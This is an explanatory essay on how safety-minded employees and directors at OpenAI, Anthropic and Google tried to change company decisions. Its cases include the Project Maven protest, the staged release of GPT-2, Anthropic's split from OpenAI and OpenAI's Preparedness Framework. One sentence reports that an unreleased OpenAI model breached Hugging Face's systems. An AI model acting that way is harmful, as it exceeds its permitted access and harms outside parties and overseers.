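# When safety-minded insiders changed decisions at leading AI companies, 2018 to 2026

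## What insiders can do, and how to tell whether it worked

Since 2018, employees, executives and directors of leading AI companies have repeatedly tried to stop, slow or change work they considered dangerous. These insiders were usually a minority. The companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and compete for customers, investors and researchers. An insider who asks a company to delay its work or turn down a contract is usually asking it to give up money or a lead.

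Some people take jobs at these companies partly in the hope of influencing them from within. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), suggested that a concerned employee can become part of the organisation's "conscience", but warned that complaints and resignations often make no difference and can backfire. Its newer page, *What should you do next?*, is more confident and refers to "dozens of examples" of current and former employees shaping the future of AI. A sceptical essay, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, argues that one extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much.

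Safety-minded insiders have quite different worries. Some object to AI being used for weapons, and so oppose selling it to an army or releasing a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen. Others care most about ordinary harm to users, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm. Others fear loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down an AI system. These insiders often disagree about priorities, so a change that one considers a success may not matter to another. For example, someone who fears loss of control may regard a military contract as a side issue, or even as a useful tie to the government, while someone who protests against the contract may regard loss of control as a distraction from harm that is already happening.

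### Five means of influence

Leverage is the ability to make a company decide differently than it otherwise would have. Insiders have five main ways to get it.

A few insiders hold formal authority. Directors can vote out a chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in November 2023. Others control a safety test that the company's own rules require, so a bad result forces some response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity in evaluations, and that this rating required stronger safeguards.

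Most employees have neither power, but they can object from within, leave, or disclose what they know to the public or the state. The economist Albert Hirschman called the first two voice and exit. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Some safety-focused OpenAI employees left in spring 2024. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company or even to acknowledge that the agreements existed. 80,000 Hours credits a public outcry with ending the practice.

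Raising concerns, resigning and disclosing information work only if someone with authority gives way. Their effect is harder to establish because that person may have had other reasons for doing so.

### How the threat of exit strengthens voice

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman asked how firms, parties and states learn that they are getting worse, and what makes them recover. Customers who dislike a product usually go to a competitor (exit), and management notices the lost revenue. Members of a party or club more often complain (voice), and its leaders hear the reasons. Voice carries more information than exit, but leaders can more easily ignore it.

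A researcher who is hard to replace can influence a decision by threatening to leave, because losing her may be worse for the company than granting her request. For the threat to work, management must believe that she would leave if refused. It must also believe that she would stay if it changed course, since otherwise conceding would not keep her.

Easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the most forceful critics go with them. In his account, loyalty keeps such people in place long enough to argue. Resigning may embarrass the company or inform the public, but afterwards the person can no longer run tests, attend meetings or threaten to quit.

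Staying also has a risk, which Hirschman illustrated with American officials during the Vietnam War. Some who doubted the war stayed in office hoping to moderate it. Their superiors treated them as official dissenters, which eased the dissenters' consciences but made their objections predictable and so easy to discount. An employee who serves as the "conscience" of an AI company could end up in the same position. Hirschman also saw that such people hesitate to leave because an organisation whose output affects everybody will still affect them after they go. A researcher who expects a catastrophe from a model, for example, is just as exposed to it after resigning.

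*Taking Voice Seriously*, a political scientist's reply to writers who favour easier exit, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily and when they can't leave at all, and that the problem arises when leaving is possible but difficult. AI researchers may well be in that position. Rivals would hire many of them immediately, but their pay is high and often rewards staying, which 80,000 Hours calls "golden handcuffs". In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman revised his assumption that voice is always a burden to the person who uses it, and allowed that it can become a benefit. If people find some reward in protesting, they may sign a petition without being close to resigning.

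### Safety frameworks and who can overrule them

A safety framework is a company's written rules for when test results require safeguards, delay or a halt. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as voluntary (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents over the following year, apparently influenced by Anthropic.

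The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes who usually does what. Before release, staff run automated tests for dangerous capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well. After a second report on the planned safeguards, the committee can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.

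The committee can only recommend. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and appoints the committee's members and chair. The chief executive can also decide without the committee, which cannot "filibuster", in the document's wording. The board may reverse a decision. Any employee may report a suspected violation and ask for a summary of the test results and the committee's recommendation. An insider who runs a required test therefore has no veto, but she gets a hearing and leaves a written record, which makes the result more awkward to overrule.

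The document also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

The dangers covered depend on which OpenAI document applies. The *Preparedness Framework* leaves out persuasion, which OpenAI says does not meet its definition of severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. It rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI itself assesses whether the risk is acceptable. When OpenAI (2026) published that document on 28 May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* remained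 the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Managers can rewrite these rules and reassign the people who apply them. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). At Anthropic, three versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic has a separate policy on reporting breaches and protecting those who report them from retaliation.

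### Five tests

Five questions help to separate real influence from the appearance of it.

1. Did a decision change? The company must have done something different with a release, a contract, a budget or an appointment.
2. Would it have changed anyway? This is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the insiders not acted.
3. Did the change last, or did the company return to its earlier course once attention had moved on?
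4. Did the activity stop, or did it move to another company?
5. Who could reverse the change, and how easily?

The first question requires distinguishing decisions from promises. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would grant outside safety researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme that followed in November 2026 appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participants: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has investigated incidents for AI companies. OpenAI changed a decision by letting them in, but the change was smaller than Altman had promised.

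Statements about future rules need the same care. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for success. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described checks during research, internal use and release. The most convincing evidence that such rules constrain a company would be a training run it stopped because the safety documentation was missing or inadequate.

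Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models counts as a decision because the company had already stopped releasing them when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about the pause on 30 November 2026. His stated reason was that safety and security measures must keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is too early to apply the third test to the pause.

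An obligation to someone outside the company is harder to drop than an internal policy, which a chief executive can undo in an afternoon. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security matters. Outside officials can press the company to comply with such a duty, whereas an employee who relies on an internal framework depends on managers and the board to enforce it.

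### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a model, but its managers are already hesitating because the model is expensive to run and did badly in some tests. Without pressure from insiders, the chance of a six-month delay is 60%. Insiders object, and the chance rises to 90%. The expected delay rises from 3.6 months (0.6 × 6) to 5.4 months (0.9 × 6), so the insiders have added 1.8 months. If the delay happens, crediting them with all six months would overstate their effect more than threefold.

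The same numbers can also be used to estimate how likely it is that insiders caused a delay that has already happened. Assume that objections never backfire by causing a release that would not otherwise have happened. Then, of every 90 delays that follow pressure, 60 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the insiders made the difference is one in three.

If a rival releases a similar model after two months, the company's own model still arrives six months late, but the public goes without one for only two months. The insiders' contribution then falls to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 months. If the rival has only a 50% chance of releasing a similar model, their contribution is 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6) = 1.2 months.

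Which figure matters depends on the harm. If the problem is a flaw specific to that model, the company can expect 1.8 extra months to fix it, if it uses the delay for that. If the worry is a capability that attackers could get from any leading model, 0.6 months is a better estimate of the time gained. If the danger comes from how the model behaves inside the company, delaying its release may achieve nothing.

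In real cases, no one knows the exact probability that a company would have made the same decision without objections from staff. The best available evidence is the company's plans from before anyone objected, the behaviour of similar companies whose staff did not protest, and signs that managers had a commercial reason to make the same decision.

### Why the record is biased

Quiet successes tend to stay secret because a manager who privately agrees to drop a project has little reason to announce it, and confidentiality rules often prevent the employee who asked from doing so. 80,000 Hours lists OpenAI employees who raised concerns "publicly and privately" about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Outsiders cannot check what was raised privately, or tell from a commitment alone whether OpenAI kept it. The other two OpenAI examples on the same page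 are people who went on to prominent work elsewhere, one of them at the British government's AI Security Institute. That work may matter a great deal, but it is not evidence that they changed any decision at OpenAI.

Companies can also benefit from misstating why they made a decision. A firm that lacks the computing power to serve a new model, or finds the model weaker than a competitor's, looks better if it says it delayed the release out of caution. That makes its safety staff seem more influential than they were. Managers may also hide the staff's influence by presenting a real concession as something they had planned all along, to avoid encouraging another petition.

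People who leave tell only their own side, and they are a skewed sample because those who won their arguments had less reason to leave. Some hold shares in the company they criticise, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism or keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements gave people who left another reason, so public accounts of earlier disputes there are probably incomplete. Dated internal messages and sworn testimony are better evidence than interviews from either side, although the parties to a lawsuit also choose what to present.

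## The Google protest against Project Maven, 2018 to 2025

Google's staff won an unusually clear concession in 2018, when the company agreed to give up a Pentagon contract that thousands of them had opposed. A week later, Google announced limits on weapons and surveillance work. The contract ended in 2019, but the military programme grew without Google, and the company withdrew the limits in 2025.

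### What Google supplied and what it hoped to earn

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence, beginning with drone video. Software would reduce the footage analysts had to search by detecting vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Google eyes*. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. But some drone crews relied on this kind of analysis to identify people to kill with missiles, according to Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*.

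Google said it was giving the Pentagon access to TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, for "non-offensive" uses. *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (The Intercept, 2018) describes an internal timeline that suggests closer involvement. In October 2017 a team from Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services, visited an air force base to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google's engineers worked continually with the military to improve it, including its user interface, and planned some object tracking as well as detection.

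Google had won the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to a Virginia company, ECS Federal, on terms that required Google's consent before press releases could name it. In the leaked emails, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She added that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, though her wording could also describe the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme.

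Black also connected Maven with a much larger contract, apparently the Pentagon's planned Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) cloud-computing deal, worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was speeding up the security certification that Google needed for such work, which she called "priceless". Google's sales staff therefore expected the small Maven contract to lead to bigger ones.

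### From disclosure to withdrawal

Early in 2018, before most of the company had heard of Maven, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google wanted the feature for sensitive military contracts. According to one source in Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, told the engineers he would postpone it. Another source said they only got it reduced in scope. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees told Bloomberg that their refusal had helped to set off the wider protest.

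In late February, word of the drone contract spread on an internal mailing list. On 6 March, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made the contract public. Diane Greene, chief executive of Google Cloud, defended the work at a staff meeting and said the contract was worth only $9 million. She also assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons.

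Employees answered with a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which became public on 4 April with about 3,000 signatures. The letter, as printed in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories demanded that Google cancel Maven at once, and that it publish and enforce a policy against ever building "warfare technology". They replied to Greene that the military could easily use the software for lethal purposes once it was delivered. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, and that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not make it any less risky for Google.

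Gizmodo reported that by mid-May nearly 4,000 people had signed and about a dozen were resigning. Some of those leaving objected to using algorithms in potentially lethal work, and others to any military work. Several complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen. One said leaving was the strongest statement they could make.

Academics supported the staff in an open letter. More than 700 had signed it by the beginning of June, and ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* lists 1,179 signatures by 25 June. The signatories feared that commanders who came to trust such software would be tempted to remove human review, and eventually to let drones kill without human supervision.

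The protesters' main concern was war, especially their own part in it. Even the academics, who came closest to worrying about loss of control, feared that armies would choose to delegate killing to machines. They did not argue that an AI system might escape its developers' control. Google could therefore meet the staff's first demand by dropping a customer, without slowing its research or changing what its models could do. A researcher who thinks the technology itself is too dangerous to build is asking for a much larger concession.

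On 31 May The Intercept published the leaked emails about money. The next morning Greene told the cloud division that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). On 7 June Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

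### Why managers gave way

The signatories made up roughly 5% of Google's full-time staff. A dozen resignations could not have hurt a company of that size, but they made it believable that more people would leave, and managers had to worry about who might go next. Many of Google's top AI researchers feared that Maven was a first step towards advanced weapons, according to Wakabayashi and Shane, and rivals were eager to hire such people. The demand was also specific enough that meeting it would probably persuade most of the others to stay.

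Google's internal forums made organising easy. The company had kept the contract from most employees for five months, but once a few people asked about it on message boards, thousands could read the answers, compare them with the press reports and sign a petition. Employees also had some reason to expect results. In 2013 engineers had threatened to resign over allegations that Google had helped with government surveillance, and Hölzle had taken their side. In 2015 employees and users had got Google to drop a ban on sexually explicit material on its blogging service.

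The contract's small size also helped, since Google could easily give up $15 million. After the leaks, Greene admitted in an internal note that the lower figure she had given was wrong. She said she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle". By then the dispute was about whether staff could trust management as well as about drones.

Managers were also divided, though there is less evidence for this. In the emails of September 2017, Black thought that publicity might do Google good and suggested announcing the deal on the company's own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned that the media would seize on any hint of AI weapons. Hölzle made concessions to the engineers over the air gap while Greene was building her strategy around government contracts. None of them is known to have opposed military work outright,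 and Li's published remarks concern Google's image.

This suggests, less flatteringly, that Google was simply protecting its brand and recruiting. Greene's reasons fit that explanation well, since she talked about the backlash and apparently not about the ethics of drone warfare. But Google had known about the risk to its image since September 2017 and had gone ahead, relying on secrecy. By June 2018 the contract was public and the staff were in revolt. The protest worked by damaging Google's brand and recruiting, as the staff who wrote the letter had intended.

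The effect of the employees' protest is harder to separate from that of the press coverage. Black expected the contract to become public eventually, and reporters would have written about a secret drone project even if nobody at Google had complained. Still, the first story relied on people who were not authorised to speak, and the petition and resignations kept the subject in the news for three months. Microsoft and Amazon, which apparently faced no staff revolt over Maven on the same scale, continued to work on it. The comparison is imperfect because Google had a reputation for idealism to lose. Even so, the protest very probably caused Google's decision not to renew the contract.

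The case for crediting staff with the AI principles is weaker. When the story broke, Google said it was already drafting "policies and safeguards" for machine learning, so it would likely have published something similar anyway. The protest probably led Google to publish the principles sooner and may have made their language on weapons stricter.

### Where the work went

Staff had asked Google to cancel Maven immediately, but the company served out the contract. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The military then kept using the same algorithms, which another company maintained.

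Google also helped with the handover. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. He added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Google had stopped building image recognition for Maven but was still prepared to rent computing power to the firm that replaced it.

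That firm was probably Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up. Kraus reports that Apple bought the company maintaining the algorithms in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work, and GeekWire reports that Apple ended Xnor.ai's work as a Maven contractor after acquiring it. If so, Apple, which had no interest in the project, took only a few weeks to make the kind of withdrawal the protesters had wanted from Google.

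Several other companies took Google's place. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* reported that Microsoft and Amazon had stepped in, and The Next Web (2019) reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, had taken up the work. Palantir's role differed from Google's. From 2018 it was one of a few organisations building a platform on which soldiers could see maps, video and Maven's detections together, and its version gradually won out over the others. According to a procurement notice cited in Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Palantir received a $91.2 million Maven contract in September 2020. Its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, but one person who worked on Maven told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

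Special forces in Somalia disconnected the first version of Maven, and for some time more than half of the system's detections were wrong. The programme still reached more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest. In 2020 an American army corps began testing Palantir's platform for targeting, and after Russia's invasion in 2022 the corps used it to pass possible targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on the busiest day. NATO bought its own version in 2025. In the first half of 2026 Maven reportedly supported the American war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president. By then the American military was using it in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon memo of 9 March 2026, obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), made the platform a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term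 funding.

The protest may have slowed Maven for a while. Kraus calls Google's departure a major setback, and one member of the Maven team claimed that the resistance at Google caused a delay that cost lives. He argued that Maven's software would have prevented a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, if the military had been able to put AI on its drone feeds sooner. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can check whether the software would have recognised the victims as civilians. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson that people who say military AI will save lives rarely specify how. Better detection could spare bystanders, but it also lets an army strike more targets.

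Information about Maven also became harder for the public to get. Soon after the controversy, the programme became exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests, and its budget is classified.

### How long Google's own limits lasted

The principles of June 2018 gave the staff less than they had asked for. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for four kinds of use:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
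- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is injuring people or directly helping someone else to injure them;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies intended for something that conflicts with generally recognised human rights or international law.

In the same document Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

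These rules might not have excluded Maven itself. Google had always maintained that the software only flagged images for people to review, so it could have argued that causing injury was not the principal purpose. Whether the surveillance clause applied depended on which norms counted as accepted. Google also interpreted the principles itself, and its reviewers found that they allowed the company to supply computing power to the next Maven contractor.

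The principles appeared to lose Google a much larger deal four months later, when it announced on 8 October 2018 that it would not bid for JEDI. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* quoted a spokesman as saying that Google could not be sure the work would align with its principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of it. He added that Google would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. Edwards (2018) recorded that Black, who had written the Maven emails, told a reporter that Google was "heavily pursuing" defence contracts of that kind.

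The commercial reasons were probably enough on their own. The Pentagon wanted a single supplier, and Amazon and Microsoft already held certificates for sensitive data that Google did not. The engineers who refused to build the air gap may have made it harder for Google to catch up, and so had some indirect influence on the outcome. But Google was behind before they refused, and other engineers could have built the feature without much difficulty.

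Google went on selling to armed forces and, unlike with Maven, did not give way when employees objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government and military. By October 2021, more than a thousand Google and Amazon employees had spoken out against the contract, according to Palestine Legal's *Retaliation Against Google Workers for Voicing Concern About Israeli Human Rights Abuses* (2021).

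On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments which share democratic values should cooperate to support national security, among other goals (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Manson gave a further reason in an interview with The Wire China, saying that friction between America and China had changed technology executives' minds and that the American military and Congress had deliberately pressed them to regard defence work as patriotic. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign group that organises technology workers, called the change a betrayal of a concession that staff had won over Maven.

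The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Nobody outside Google could enforce it, and the executives who withdrew it did not need the consent of the employees who had asked for it. The decision on Maven lasted longer, but mainly because other companies had taken the work and Google had no contract left to resume. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks.

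Employees were by then in a weaker position to resist. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said in Beatrice Nolan's (2026) article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company had learned from the protest and "started to crack down on internal communication". It closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, she said, which made it harder for staff to organise. She also blamed employees' weaker position on layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry, and on managers' hope that AI might replace engineers. She had already left Google, so she presumably knew about some of the closures only from former colleagues.

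In April 2019 two other employees accused Google of retaliating against them for organising, which included a walkout the previous November by some 20,000 staff over sexual harassment (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*).

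## Delayed releases and attempts at independent oversight, 2014 to 2023

The Google staff who opposed Maven had no say over the contract, so they had to pressure the managers who did. At OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind (a London AI company that Google bought in 2014), some of the most worried people were founders, directors or senior researchers. They held back models they thought risky and tried to set up boards that could overrule management. The delays lasted months at most. The boards had considerable formal powers, but none is known to have stopped a release before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

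### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version. GPT-2 was a language model, trained to predict the next word of a text, and could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in fairly convincing prose. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as the published version.

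OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model, along with its training code and data, because people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway and that it was "not sure" the decision was right. It hoped to limit how many groups published such a model at first, to give the field time to discuss what to do.

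Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, one of its senior researchers, co-wrote the announcement with five others. People worried about misuse were therefore already close to the decision and didn't have to organise a petition. OpenAI also had no product to sell at the time, so it lost little by waiting.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction to the delayed release among language researchers, who said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was looking for publicity. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model, according to Fortune (2025).

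In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, making a model available in steps or to chosen users first. It published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, while outside partners studied the full model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Following OpenAI's example, Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and the developers of Grover, a similar system, at first withheld their largest versions.

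Others moved to publish their own copies without waiting for OpenAI. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He later changed his mind, but in late August two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, published a copy of the full-sized model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, estimated that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They reused much of Grover's code and got similar results to OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that many others could do the same, and that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. The students also published their training data, which was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown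 University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Researchers at Cornell had found that people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, so the extra risk seemed small. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged it could not know of every threat. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector also caught only about 95% of the model's text, and the company had said in August that a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

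Safety concerns clearly caused this delay, since AI researchers normally published their models and OpenAI had no commercial reason to wait. But the public waited only about six months for a model of that size, because of the Brown students. OpenAI had a different reason for waiting the last two months or so. Other developers had released larger models by then, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release.

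It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean the precautions were unnecessary, or that the model was still too unreliable to be worth misusing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay by Jack Clark, another co-author of the announcement, looking back on the decision. Clark thought someone can be right about a future danger and still be unlikely to get the timing right. By 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

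Developers continued to use staged release after GPT-2, but it works only while the developer keeps control of the model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that someone leaked the weights 12 days later. From 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, the next model in the series, which gave it a commercial reason to withhold weights and makes its later caution harder to distinguish from ordinary business.

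### The founding of Anthropic, 2020 to 2021

Clark, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, soon left to start a competitor. The dispute that led them to leave went back at least to OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if another safety-conscious project came close to being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This "merge and assist" clause was meant to prevent a race in which each side skipped precautions for fear of losing.

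In an April 2026 New Yorker article, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations with Microsoft, with the clause at the top. Altman agreed to that demand. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that it existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman said he did not remember the exchange.

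Months later, according to Dario Amodei's notes, Altman accused him and Daniela of plotting a coup. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". In late 2020 Amodei, then vice president for research, resigned with six other senior staff, and they founded Anthropic early the next year. Seven more OpenAI employees soon followed, as Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*.

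Amodei has been more diplomatic in public. He told Fortune (2023) that the group's members trusted each other and believed that models would keep improving with more compute but also needed alignment or safety work. Two people familiar with the split told the Financial Times in May 2021 that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment, according to a passage reproduced in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*. These explanations are compatible, but the most detailed one comes largely from the notes of a man who now runs a rival company.

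Amodei first tried to change the company from within, which Hirschman calls "voice", and left when that failed. He seemed to have won the argument over the charter, but another clause in the same deal made the concession nearly worthless.

A threat to leave had worked better at OpenAI a few years before. Executives had discussed a "countries plan", in which governments would compete to fund the company for fear of being left behind. One adviser, Page Hedley, was appalled that this might amount to selling a dangerous technology to Vladimir Putin. The New Yorker reports that executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to losing staff than to the risk of war. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says he was never serious about the plan, so executives might have dropped it anyway. Still, the employees had a specific demand,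 and Altman could keep them by agreeing to it. Amodei, by contrast, apparently distrusted Altman himself by late 2020, and it is hard to see what promise would have kept him at the company.

### The first Claude, 2022 to 2023

Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Amodei, the chief executive, decided to continue safety testing inside the company instead of releasing it. Perrigo writes that Amodei feared starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

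The delay therefore lasted about seven to nine months, but the race Amodei feared started after about three. In an interview reported by NDTV in February 2026, he said Anthropic felt free to release its own chatbot once another company had released one, and that "probably the world gained a few months". He also thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

By Amodei's account, a rival's launch changed the decision. No test result is known to have changed it, so safety testing alone does not explain those dates. He had still waited for a safety reason, which was to slow the whole industry, but that kind of delay loses its purpose as soon as one competitor launches. Amodei compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has an incentive to betray the other.

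Withholding Claude may have delayed the race by even less than a few months. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to rush the launch of ChatGPT. If so, Claude's existence offset some of the delay gained by withholding it.

This is relevant to whether Anthropic's founders were right to leave OpenAI. On a favourable reading, they gained authority they had lacked there and used it to delay Claude's release, giving up what may have been billions of dollars, and to write the Responsible Scaling Policy, which rivals then imitated. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company that succeeds commercially while following strict rules puts pressure on its competitors to match those rules.

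On the unfavourable reading, they gave OpenAI another competitor and removed some of its most forceful internal critics. By March 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion and was selling Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. Critics told Perrigo that building such models increases the pressure to compete, even if the company also does safety research.

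Both readings are probably correct. Anthropic seems to have sped up the adoption of safety frameworks, but it also intensified the race, and competition can weaken voluntary rules. The departure made the world safer only if the rules it spread restrain companies more than the extra competitor hurries them. Nobody can know how OpenAI would have behaved if the group had stayed, though the Microsoft deal suggests the group was losing influence there.

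### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's technical documentation. The company launched the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. It said it had spent six of those months aligning GPT-4, using adversarial tests and lessons from ChatGPT.

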